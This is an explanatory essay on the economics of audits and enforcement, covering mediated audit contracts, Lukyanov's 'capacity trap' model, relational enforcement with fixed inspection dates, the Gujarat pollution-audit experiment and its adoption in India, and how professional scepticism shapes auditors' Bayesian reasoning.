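A rule about limits also has a practical advantage, because outsiders can more easily check that a regulator inspected every firm in a category than that it inspected 20% of them at random. But the device depends on the firm's freedom to walk away, so it fits licences and permits better than income tax. Taxpayers can't reject their tax bill, so a tax authority has no equally simple way to make itself worse off if it skips an audit.

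Pollrich lets the authority decide whether to audit but limits what it knows. In his example, a buyer orders goods from a supplier whose production costs may be high or low. The supplier has a reason to claim high costs, because that brings a better price. The buyer wants to learn the true costs so she can order the right quantity. But if she learns them before deciding whether to audit, she has no reason to pay for an audit, and then the supplier has no reason to tell the truth.

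In Pollrich's solution, the supplier reports his costs to a mediator, who draws a contract at random, with odds that depend on the report. The contract sets the penalty for each possible audit finding. The buyer sees the contract but not the report, and she decides whether to audit after the supplier has delivered. The mediator controls how uncertain she is about the supplier's costs when she decides.

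The buyer audits only when she has enough doubt about a supplier's costs. Suppose an audit costs her 2 and she collects 16 if it shows that a supplier on a high-cost contract really has low costs. She will audit only if at least one in eight suppliers on that contract has low costs. If there are 100 low-cost and 100 high-cost suppliers, and the mediator gives the high-cost contract only to the high-cost ones, she will never audit. If he also gives it to 15 low-cost suppliers, they make up about 13% of the group and an audit is worth its cost. Suppliers could create the same doubt by choosing between contracts at random, but each would have to be indifferent between the contracts. When the mediator makes the random choice for them, the buyer can set terms that fit their costs more closely.

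The mediator needs no stake in the outcome, and the buyer audits out of ordinary self-interest. Pollrich suggests that negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency and the firms it regulates work out a rule together, could serve as the mediator. The mediator has to keep the reports secret, because a buyer who knew that a supplier's costs were high would again have no reason to audit.

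## Reports that recur and an auditor who stays silent

A developer that reports every quarter gives the auditor four chances a year to catch a false report. With an audit probability of 0.25 and a detection rate of 0.8, the auditor catches a false report with probability 0.2. If all four reports are false, the auditor catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59.

A 0.59 chance of being caught at least once does not necessarily deter cheating more than a 0.2 chance on a single report, because the gains from cheating add up too. Four false reports at 10 each bring in 40. If the developer loses 50 every time the auditor catches it, its expected loss is 4 × 0.2 × 50 = 40, so cheating is as attractive as with a single report. If the enforcer imposes at most one penalty a year, the expected loss is about 30, and the developer can expect to gain by cheating all year.

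Repetition helps more when evidence lasts. So far each audit has covered only the latest report, as when an inspector measures a chimney's smoke on the day of the visit. If the developer must keep its logs for a year, an audit can cover the last four reports, so a single false report can be audited four times instead of once. The chance of catching it rises from 0.2 to 0.59 if each audit is a fresh chance to spot the problem, and to 0.55 if a problem missed by one audit will be missed by every later one. In either case, an audit rate of about 7% a quarter deters as well as 25% did before. The auditor visits less often but reads about as many reports, since each visit covers four of them.

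### What a firm learns when no auditor comes

These calculations assume that the developer knows the audit rate. In practice it must estimate the rate partly from experience, and after a long period without an audit it may doubt that the auditor can carry one out. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models this doubt with a firm and an inspector who each know something about themselves that the other doesn't.

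The firm is either committed to compliance and obeys the rule whatever the inspector does, or strategic and breaks the rule when it gains from doing so. The inspector is either functioning or constrained. A functioning inspector chooses between low and high effort. High effort makes an audit more likely but not certain, since problems with access or administration can still prevent it. A constrained inspector can only audit at a low fixed rate. Both sides see whether an audit takes place and whether it finds a violation. An audit can miss a violation but never finds one at a compliant firm. Finding a violation ends the relationship, for example because the firm loses its licence.

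When a period passes without an audit, the inspector learns nothing about the firm's conduct, but the firm gets some evidence that the inspector is constrained, because constrained inspectors audit less often than functioning ones.

In one of Lukyanov's examples, the game lasts two periods. A constrained inspector audits 2% of the time, while a functioning one audits 10% of the time with low effort and 98% with high effort. An audit detects a violation with probability 0.98. The firm gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one, so detection leaves it 5 worse off. By the deterrence condition, a strategic firm complies in the last period only if it thinks the chance of an audit is at least 1/(0.98 × 5), or about 20%. At the start, the firm thinks there is a 72% chance that the inspector is constrained, and the inspector thinks there is a 5% chance that the firm is committed.

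In the equilibrium that Lukyanov constructs, a functioning inspector uses high effort about two-thirds of the time in the first period, which puts the overall audit probability at that 20% threshold. If no audit happens, the firm's estimate of the probability that the inspector is constrained rises from 72% to 89%. The firm then expects an audit with a probability of only 13%, even if a functioning inspector makes full effort, so a strategic firm is certain to violate the rule. A functioning inspector foresees this and makes full effort, but the probability of an undetected violation is still 83%, compared with 12% after a clean audit, meaning one that finds nothing.

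Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. Every functioning inspector tries as hard as possible, but every strategic firm still breaks the rule because it expects too few audits to deter it.

Greater willingness to audit doesn't restore deterrence in the trap, although an auditor who cared more about catching violations did reduce cheating in the one-report inspection game. A functioning inspector is already doing all it can, and the firm doubts its ability rather than its motivation. Even if a functioning inspector could audit with certainty, the firm would expect an audit only 13% of the time, because it thinks the inspector is probably constrained.

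High effort also makes the next missed audit more damaging. If the firm thinks functioning inspectors make little effort, it expects them to miss 90% of audits and constrained inspectors to miss 98%, so another missed audit hardly changes its opinion of which type it faces. If it thinks functioning inspectors make full effort, it expects a constrained inspector to be 49 times as likely to miss an audit. If the example continued to a third period after a second missed audit, the firm would expect about a 2% chance of an audit, although neither type of inspector has become less capable.

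In other models, the monitor gives up. According to Lukyanov, a 2022 paper by Marinovic and Szydlowski studies a monitor whose ability is uncertain and depends on costly investment. Unpunished shirking reveals that the monitor is ineffective and discourages further investment. Lukyanov's inspector has no such reason to relax after a missed audit, because missing an audit doesn't make the firm seem more honest. A low audit rate is therefore poor evidence that an inspector has lost interest, unless one also knows how many audits it could have carried out.

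### How long the silence has to last

The two-period example shows only one possible equilibrium. For a relationship with no fixed end, Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits leads to the trap in every equilibrium, if several conditions hold. Even with low effort, a functioning inspector must carry out more audits than a constrained one, so that each missed audit makes it more likely that the inspector is constrained. The constrained inspector's audit rate must be too low to deter a violation in a single period, and the high-effort rate must be high enough to deter one. An audit must be worth carrying out when a violation is certain. The inspector must also not be too confident that the firm is committed to compliance, because the inspector would then see little point in making an effort.

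The run of missed audits that the proof requires can be very long. In one example, a constrained inspector audits 2% of the time, a functioning one audits 20% or 80% of the time, and the firm starts with even odds on which it faces. If both sides value the next period half as much as the present one, 61 missed audits in a row are enough. If they value it 90% as much, the run must reach 575, which would take almost 144 years of quarterly reports. At 99%, it must reach 9,892. Patient firms have more to lose from a finding that ends the relationship, so the proof guarantees that they cheat only once they are far more certain that the inspector is constrained.

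These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so a trap may begin much sooner, as it does after one missed audit in the two-period example. But the theorem is no evidence that traps are common. It also doesn't cover a regulator that fines a firm but keeps supervising it, because Lukyanov assumes that detection ends the relationship.

Since the firm's doubts come from the difference between good and bad inspectors, narrowing that difference might help. Lukyanov compares two systems. In the first, constrained inspectors audit 10% of the time and functioning ones up to 70%. In the second, the rates are about 10.6% and 40%. Most inspectors in this example are constrained, so the small increase in their rate offsets the large drop in the other, and the average stays the same. The second system does less harm over two periods, but the expected loss falls only from 12.96 to 12.94.

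### What one clean audit does

A clean audit improves the reputations of both the inspector and the firm. In the two-period example, the firm's estimate of the probability that the inspector is constrained falls from 72% to 7%, because a constrained inspector rarely manages to audit. The inspector's estimate of the probability that the firm is committed rises only from 5% to 9%, because about half of strategic firms comply in the first period and would also pass.

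A functioning inspector then uses high effort only 13% of the time, down from 66%. The firm still expects an audit with a probability of 20%, because it now believes the inspector is probably able to carry one out.

Even after the inspector's reputation improves, further missed audits can revive the firm's doubts. The inspector's trust in the firm, however, never falls while the relationship lasts, because missed audits leave it unchanged and clean audits can only raise it. Enough clean audits can therefore move beliefs permanently out of the range where one of Lukyanov's proofs guarantees a trap. He doesn't claim that the firm complies from then on, and an inspector who trusts the firm has less reason to make an effort.

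Because clean audits matter so much, a public list of violations is a poor record of enforcement. An outsider who knows only that a firm has no finding against it can't tell whether it passed ten audits or never had one. Some firms without findings are honest, but the dishonest ones increasingly tend to be those with constrained inspectors, because functioning inspectors catch the others.

### Inspections on fixed dates

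In Lukyanov's model, the inspector's reputation is the firm's belief about the inspector's ability. In *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024), everyone knows what the inspector can do, and it keeps its reputation by inspecting whenever the firm expects it to.

Compliance in this model is a condition that lasts for a while, like the state of a bank's internal controls. Shocks arrive at random, and each one leaves the firm either compliant or in breach. Effort makes compliance more likely but can't guarantee it. The firm always knows its own state and reports it to the inspector, who can verify the report only by paying for an inspection. An inspection reveals only the firm's present state, so it can't detect a breach that the firm has already repaired.

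Achim and Knoepfle look for the cheapest arrangement in which the firm makes full effort and always tells the truth. In that arrangement, the inspector pays for inspections whose results it already knows, because the firm would notice if it stopped. If nobody came on a day when the firm expected an inspection, the firm would conclude that the inspector was no longer vigilant and stop making an effort. The model has the firm leave at that point, as a stand-in for a longer decline in which the firm shirks and the inspector responds with heavy fines. The inspector would lose more from this breakdown than it would save by skipping the inspection.

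The inspections follow a fixed cycle because a firm can spot a missed inspection only if it knows when to expect one. If the date were random, the inspector could put off the visit and the firm would assume the date hadn't come up yet. An inspector that can't commit will choose at random between an early date and a late one only if both are equally good for it. It therefore loses nothing by always choosing the earliest possible date, and Achim and Knoepfle show that doing so doesn't weaken the firm's incentives.

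Suppose shocks arrive once a year on average and a firm making full effort is compliant after 90% of them. Full effort costs the firm 1 a year, the most it can lose is 50, and both sides discount the future at 5% a year. The formulas then prescribe an inspection after every 2.7 years of unbroken compliance.

Inspections stop while the firm reports a breach. The inspector does not need to check such a report, because a compliant firm would have to pay fines if it falsely confessed and would gain nothing. In the example, the firm pays a running fine of about 1.6 a year until it reports that it has recovered, and the inspection clock then restarts from zero.

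The firm also pays a lump sum when it first reports the breach. The sum is zero just after an inspection, about 2.5 a year later, 8.4 after two years and 17 just before the next inspection. If the sum didn't rise, a firm with a new breach would keep quiet and hope to recover before the next inspection. The drawback is that a firm whose breach happens late in the cycle pays more than one whose breach happens early, even if both report immediately. Achim and Knoepfle compare these terms to a programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which reduces penalties and suspends inspections for firms that disclose their own violations early.

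Occasional inspections deter in this model only because the effects of effort last. As shocks become more frequent, today's effort has less and less influence on what an inspector will see next year, so inspections have to be closer together, and their cost grows without limit. Very rare shocks also make enforcement expensive, because effort then seldom changes anything.

The paper opens with the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of weak oversight. By 2018 the US aviation regulator was letting Boeing certify nearly all of its own work, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight". The case shows the danger of relying on self-reports without inspections, but it is weak evidence for the model's mechanism, in which a missed inspection leads the firm to stop making an effort.

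### When random timing is better

An inspector who could commit to random timing would need far fewer inspections. Achim and Knoepfle describe a scheme in which a firm that reports compliance faces the same chance of inspection every day. With the numbers used above, a firm that hides a breach avoids a running fine of about 1.17 a year and loses about 26.7 if an inspection exposes it. An inspection rate of 1.17/26.7, or 4.4% a year, is therefore enough to keep it honest, which works out to about one inspection per 23 years of compliance. The fixed cycle's total discounted cost is about seven times as high, because a firm that knows the date of the next inspection can use the time until then to recover.

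That advantage depends on the evidence disappearing once the firm recovers. If the firm had to keep logs it couldn't alter, an inspection on a known date would also expose repaired breaches, and random timing would probably save much less. Achim and Knoepfle don't model such records.

They suggest two ways to make random timing credible. One is to separate planning from execution, as in German banking supervision, where the European Central Bank or the national supervisor BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out. The body that schedules an inspection then saves nothing by skipping it. The other is for an inspector with many firms to inspect a fixed share of them and publish the results, so that firms can't predict their own turn but can see whether the total falls. The Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year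 to April 2021.

*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, which Achim published under the name Peter Wagner, adds that this is much harder in an industry with a few large firms, such as aircraft manufacturing. If an inspector oversees three firms and visits none of them in a year, that could easily be chance. The same difficulty would arise with a handful of AI developers.

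Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, start with a regulator that can commit to a policy in advance. It imposes no fines, but it publishes what each inspection reveals about the quality of a firm's product, and the firm earns more when its reputation is good. They find that random inspections at a constant rate are best when the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm making an effort. If the firm knows the dates in advance, it can work hard just before each inspection and slack off afterwards, which the paper calls "window dressing". The paper's example is restaurant hygiene.

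Fixed inspection dates are best when the regulator mainly wants information, for example to find safety hazards. A random schedule would sometimes send it back to a firm it had just inspected, where it would learn little because it already knows the firm's quality. If both aims matter, the best policy gives each firm a period without inspections after each visit. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some of the firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool from which it picks at random.

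Varas and colleagues use this to explain why the US aviation regulator requires aircraft checks at set intervals, typically every 400 to 600 flight hours for the most frequent kind. Wagner and Knoepfle offer another explanation, that a regulator that cannot commit to a schedule needs predictable inspections to show it is still vigilant. If they are right, a regulator that could prove it was following a random schedule should want to switch to one, whereas a regulator whose purpose is to find hazards should keep the fixed dates. Achim and Knoepfle argue that truthful self-reports remove the informational reason for fixed dates, because the regulator already knows the firm's state. In aviation this would help only with faults the operator knows about.

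### An auditor who may not explain itself

Some neutral reporting rules would let an auditor publish what an audit found but not announce a suspicion or explain why no audit took place. None of these papers studies such a rule, so its effects can only be inferred.

In a capacity trap, forbidding the auditor to announce suspicions probably weakens deterrence very little, because a strategic firm already assumes that a functioning auditor suspects it and is trying to investigate. Outside the trap, an announcement might deter the firm by making an audit seem more likely. But an auditor who visits only when suspicious reveals the suspicion by visiting, so the ban works best if most visits follow a fixed schedule or are chosen at random.

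Forbidding explanations could be more harmful. Suppose a capable auditor loses three months to a dispute over access to a data centre. If it can't say so, the developer may conclude that it has no staff. Permission to explain would help only if the developer could check the explanation, since an auditor with no staff would also blame a temporary delay. A neutral auditor could instead publish its budget, its staff numbers and a log of every completed audit, including the clean ones. This would give the developer direct evidence of whether the auditor can act, without accusing anyone.

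A public draw makes most explanations unnecessary. Lukyanov notes that if all inspectors audited at the same fixed rate, a missed audit would reveal nothing about their capacity. If a public draw selects one report in four, a developer whose report isn't selected learns nothing about the auditor. But a developer whose report is selected has good reason to doubt that the auditor can do the job if no audit follows.

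Fixed dates also give each visit an innocent explanation, but in Achim and Knoepfle's model a single missed inspection ends the firm's cooperation. A silent auditor could not prevent this, even if the reason was illness. If the rule accepted excuses, auditors could use them to save the cost of a visit. It would be safer to have a substitute carry out the inspection on the same day.

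## Pollution audits in Gujarat and who pays the auditor

In the models of recurring reports, an auditor who finds a violation reports it. But an auditor whose income depends on the reporting party has a reason not to, so lenient bias is likely. Economists measured this bias in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, by running two audit systems side by side and sending a second team to repeat the auditors' measurements.

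### How factories bought their audits

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the Gujarat study. In response to the lawsuit, the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit from an outside firm. Auditors visit a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

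*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which plants chose and paid their own auditors. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency brought in business. This happened despite safeguards that seemed strong. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

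Many auditors appear not to have been doing the work, judging by their prices. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time), but plants paid 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The board had so little faith in the reports that it barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up.

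### The experiment

The study covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed audit system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

The reform assigned each plant a random auditor, whom the plant could not replace. A central fund paid 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the auditor reported. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

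Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Comparing the auditors' readings with the colleges' shows how truthful the auditors were under each system.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
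| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The figures for particulates, the solid particles in smoke, suggest that auditors had been inventing readings just below the limit. Under the old system, nearly three-quarters of their readings fell there, but 59% of the repeat measurements were over the limit. If plants had been cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, the repeat measurements would also have clustered just below the limit. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors did, perhaps because auditors found it cheaper to invent a figure just under the limit than to measure, even when a chimney was clean.

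Some of the difference could have arisen even if auditors reported honestly, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day, whereas the colleges came unannounced. But advance notice hardly explains why so many readings fell just below the limit, and plants under the reform also knew the auditors' dates.

The reform changed how individual firms reported, rather than simply attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reform than under the existing system.

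About six months after the last audits, a survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the reform polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was 0.30 standard deviations for water pollutants, but for air pollutants it was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, puts the overall reduction at 28%, but the paper reports it in standard deviations.

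The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants. One measure of organic pollution in water averaged 191 milligrams per litre in the repeat measurements, against a limit of 30. A cut of 0.30 standard deviations, or about 60 milligrams, would still leave an average plant at more than four times the limit.

The estimate also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, about half its original size. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because these plants had a record of violations and other samples from them were also far above average. The evidence that auditors became more truthful is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much plants cleaned up.

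### Paying for accuracy instead of accusations

The old system had frequent audits but a low detection rate. If every violation the auditors reported was real, they reported about 35% of the readings over the limit, and only 12% for particulates. Under the reform, they reported about 86%. By the deterrence condition, a yearly audit with no false alarms deters a violation if the penalty is at least 2.9 times the gain under the old system, or 8.4 times for particulates, and 1.2 times under the reform. These detection rates are upper estimates, because some reported violations may have been mistakes.

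Paying auditors for each violation they found, as some tax inspectors are paid, could also have raised detection, but it would have tempted them to invent violations. In Gujarat, auditors earned more for matching the repeat measurement, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Their readings under the reform were still slightly lower on average than the colleges', so the reform doesn't seem to have made them hostile.

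A fixed fee removes the auditor's stake in clearing the plant but gives the auditor no reason to do the work. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of travel, sampling and laboratory tests under the reform at about 26,000 rupees per audit. An auditor could have saved that money by inventing the results, but the repeat measurements made this risky. If an auditor makes 15 visits in a year and each has a 20% chance of a repeat, the chance of at least one repeat is about 96%.

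The accuracy bonus was probably too small to explain the auditors' honesty. An auditor in the most accurate half kept 26,500 rupees after spending 26,000 on the work, while one who invented everything and fell into the least accurate quarter kept 35,000. The cost of the work varied, so honesty may have paid better for some auditors, but the others probably also feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme.

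### Which part of the reform worked

The sample was too small to test each change separately, so the experiment shows only the effect of the whole package. Duflo and colleagues make a plausible but untested argument that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, auditors could keep a higher fee as profit or pass some of it back to the plant. With repeat measurements but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win clients.

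Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. At that point, pollution reported under the reform jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, while reports under the old system stayed flat. But reported pollution under the reform had also started high in the first year and fallen each season. If pollution in Gujarat is usually worst in the first season, honest reports would rise at the start of every year even without the new pay. The flat reports under the old system don't rule this out, because invented readings wouldn't follow the seasons.

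The evidence on repeat measurements is also tentative. When the colleges began repeating measurements at plants under the old system, auditors whose work had recently been checked became more accurate there. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, so the risk of a check may improve honesty even without independence.

Another difficulty is that each year between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit, although the penalty could be closure. Some had changed products or closed, but a very dirty plant could also decide not to file to avoid an honest audit. The figures on auditors' honesty cover only plants that filed. When Duflo and colleagues adjust for known differences between plants that filed and those that didn't, the fall in false reports of compliance shrinks from 23 to 19 percentage points. The pollution survey avoids this problem because it included both.

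### The regulator's willingness to punish

More truthful audits deter pollution only if plants expect the board to act on them. The board's records show that it used its harshest penalties (closure warnings and cutting off a plant's electricity) in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when a reading was over ten times the limit. This may be why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. For a plant slightly over the limit, the penalty (L in the deterrence condition) was often no more than a warning letter, so better detection made little difference.

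The records cover penalties that followed the board's own inspections. It is reasonable to infer that plants expected similar penalties after a bad audit, but the records don't show this directly. If the board had ignored the audits, as it largely had before, it would probably have received honest reports, but the plants would not have polluted less.

More frequent inspections by the board itself raised compliance only slightly. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment, run at the same time as the first, that doubled the inspection rate for some plants by adding visits chosen at random.

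Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections were badly targeted. When the board chooses which plants to inspect, half of them get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Using a model fitted to the data, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the board chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimate that the average inspection cost plants about half as much in the group with extra visits as in the other group, because random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters.

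Assigning auditors at random helped in the audit experiment because it stopped plants from picking a lenient one. In the inspection experiment, choosing plants at random sent inspectors to plants that the board had little reason to punish. Equal treatment therefore had a drawback, as it did in the example of two developers with different gains from cheating. The board's discretion has limits too. Duflo and colleagues find that the board knows little about how much each plant pollutes, so honest audits could help it choose where to inspect.

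### What Gujarat and India adopted

The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it needed the High Court's permission, which came only in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants have paid a fixed fee. The board did not adopt the repeat measurements. 3ie reports that, as of 2019, the board's officials still checked the audit reports instead of sending a second team to the plants. An official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the practicable suggestions.

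The statewide system therefore lacks what was probably the auditors' main reason to take real readings. Plants can no longer choose their auditor, but an auditor who invents readings is unlikely to be caught unless the numbers look wrong on paper. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports any measurement of how truthful the statewide audits have been, so it is unknown whether the original result has lasted.

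Researchers from the same team later tested a market for particulate emissions in Surat. J-PAL reports that plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than plants under the usual rules. Devices in the chimneys sent live readings to the regulator. Such readings could reduce the need for auditors, but plants in both groups had the devices, so the trial measured the effect of emissions trading, not of the monitoring.

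The pollution regulators of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of Gujarat's scheme but changed nothing, partly because neither state had a system of outside auditors to reform. India then adopted one part of the scheme nationally. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change issued in August 2025, require random assignment of auditors and bar them from having a financial interest in the project they audit. The rules leave auditors' fees to later guidelines and also let auditors accept audits assigned by the company behind a project. If companies can use such audits to meet their legal duties, they could shop for auditors again.

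Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national system also needs a central fund for fees and repeat audits in the riskiest cases. The rules require a designated agency to monitor auditors' performance but do not list repeat measurements among its duties. According to Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms*, that agency is the National Productivity Council, an autonomous body under the government department that promotes industry. This arrangement protects auditors better from pressure by individual plants than from pressure by a government that wants industry to grow.

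### Where else the conditions are similar

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* (McAllister, 2012) is a legal study of such arrangements. The European Union's carbon market covered more than 11,000 sites, whose operators hired private verifiers to check their yearly emissions reports. California and Massachusetts had similar rules. The United States also planned to use outside verifiers for food imports, where government inspectors had examined only 115,000 of 9.1 million shipments in 2006.

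These programmes resemble Gujarat's old system in that the reporting party chooses and pays the verifier, and the regulator has too few staff to check much itself. They also rely on accreditation to keep verifiers honest, as Gujarat relied on certificates. McAllister nevertheless favours wider use of private verifiers, provided that agencies take on "auditing the auditors", which includes making and enforcing rules on who may act as a verifier, how companies choose one and how verifiers do their work.

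Gujarat's repeat measurements may be hard to copy in some of these programmes. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later, but checking a verifier's judgment of a year of carbon records may mean repeating the whole review. The European rules that McAllister describes also let verifiers treat errors below 2% or 5%, depending on the site, as immaterial. Instead of reporting emissions just below a limit, a company with a lenient verifier could be tempted to understate them by slightly less than that percentage.

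Random assignment also has a bigger drawback where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. Duflo and colleagues give the audit of company accounts as an example, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

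## Whether auditors of company accounts should start from doubt

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the business fairly. The company's managers prepare the accounts, so they are the reporting party. Overstating profits may bring them bonuses, a higher share price or cheaper loans, and they control many of the records the auditor relies on. The auditor has to be independent of the company, but that doesn't determine how far she should believe its managers. Auditing rules require "professional scepticism", and accountants disagree about whether that means a neutral starting belief or some initial doubt.

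### Two views of scepticism

*Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Quadackers, Groot and Wright, 2014) describes two positions. Auditors who start from neutrality neither believe nor disbelieve a company's managers, while those who start from presumptive doubt assume some dishonesty unless the evidence indicates otherwise.

*An Inquiry into the Concept of Professional Skepticism* (Toba, 2019) describes neutrality as the accounting profession's traditional position. An audit starts from tentative mutual trust, because auditors depend on the company's staff for records and explanations. On this view, a sceptical auditor questions what staff tell her without assuming that they are lying.

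The accounting scholar Mark Nelson, who surveyed the research in 2009, favoured presumptive doubt. By his definition, auditors are sceptical when their judgments and decisions reflect a heightened assessment of the risk that a claim by management is wrong, given the information they have. An auditor who keeps an open mind but rates the risk no higher than anyone else would is therefore not especially sceptical.

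According to Toba, managers claim that their accounts are correct, and the auditor's job is to find evidence that substantiates the claim. Someone who sets out to substantiate a claim tends to notice what supports it and explain away what doesn't. If the job biases auditors towards belief in this way, one who starts out neutral may end up lenient, which supports the case for starting from doubt.

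Toba cites a review of disciplinary cases from the 1990s, which found that auditors who lacked scepticism often also gathered too little evidence and relied too much on management. These cases are a skewed sample, since they include only audits that went wrong. Toba also cites a former practitioner's recollection that audit partners too often accepted a client's view for the current year and agreed to fix the problem in the next.

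Toba thinks auditors need both neutrality and doubt, and should move between them as the risks change. He also distinguishes how deeply an auditor doubts a claim from how many claims she doubts. An auditor with limited time could start from doubt about a few risky items, such as sales booked in the last week of the year, and stay neutral about the rest.

### What the rules say

American standards moved away from trust after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed in 2002. A new fraud standard required auditors to set aside their past experience with a company and their belief in its managers' integrity. Toba says this standard deleted the profession's neutrality statements but did not replace them with presumptive doubt.

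The neutral wording survived elsewhere. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of public companies. The next year the board adopted some of the profession's existing standards as interim standards (Federal Register, 2024). One of them was *AS 1015*, under which the auditor "neither assumes that management is dishonest nor assumes unquestioned honesty".

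The replacement, the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), lists "not assuming that management is honest or dishonest" as part of scepticism. This is a small change from the old sentence, which ruled out only unquestioned honesty, so an auditor could presume that managers were honest as long as she asked questions. The new wording rules out presumptions of honesty and dishonesty equally. The standard also calls for auditors to consider their own potential bias and management's.

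Many other countries use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its revised fraud standard, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The standard's requirements on scepticism mostly concern what auditors do. Auditors must recognise throughout the audit that fraud could exist, and investigate inconsistent answers and documents that may not be authentic. They can't use the inherent limits of audits to excuse weak evidence.

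An IAASB fact sheet (2025) says auditors must not design their tests to favour evidence for or against management's claims. It also says the board removed wording that could undermine scepticism. Unbiased tests don't require a neutral starting belief, because an auditor who thinks fraud is likely can still look for evidence on both sides.

Auditors can also be biased toward expecting one kind of problem. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, warns that auditors who focus on the risk of honest error may overlook fraud.

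### How a starting belief changes the evidence

Under Bayes' rule, an auditor's belief after seeing a piece of evidence depends on the starting belief. The rule multiplies the starting odds of fraud by how many times likelier the evidence is under fraud than under honesty. For example, if delivery notes for several large sales are three times as likely to be missing when the accounts are fraudulent, finding them missing triples the auditor's odds of fraud, so an auditor who started with more doubt still ends with more.

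An auditor who initially thinks fraud is 2% likely starts with odds of 2 to 98. The missing notes raise the odds to 6 to 98, a probability of about 6%. An auditor who initially thinks fraud is 20% likely starts with odds of 20 to 80, which rise to 60 to 80, or about 43%. The table repeats the calculation for more warning signs of the same strength, assuming each is independent of the others.

| Starting belief in fraud | After one sign | After two | After three |
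|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 16% | 36% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% | 87% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |

The more trusting auditor is still less suspicious after three signs than the doubtful one is after the first. The last row shows neutrality taken literally, as even odds between honesty and fraud. Few auditors could work that way, since a single missing document would raise their estimated probability of fraud to three-quarters. The American rule is better read as a ban on deciding before seeing the evidence, which leaves the auditor to choose a sensible starting probability based on the company's circumstances.

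An auditor who starts out thinking fraud is more likely has to do more work at honest companies. If auditors sign only when they put the probability of fraud at 2% or less, one who starts at 2% already meets that threshold. One who starts at 20% needs three pieces of reassuring evidence, each three times as likely to appear at an honest company as at a fraudulent one.

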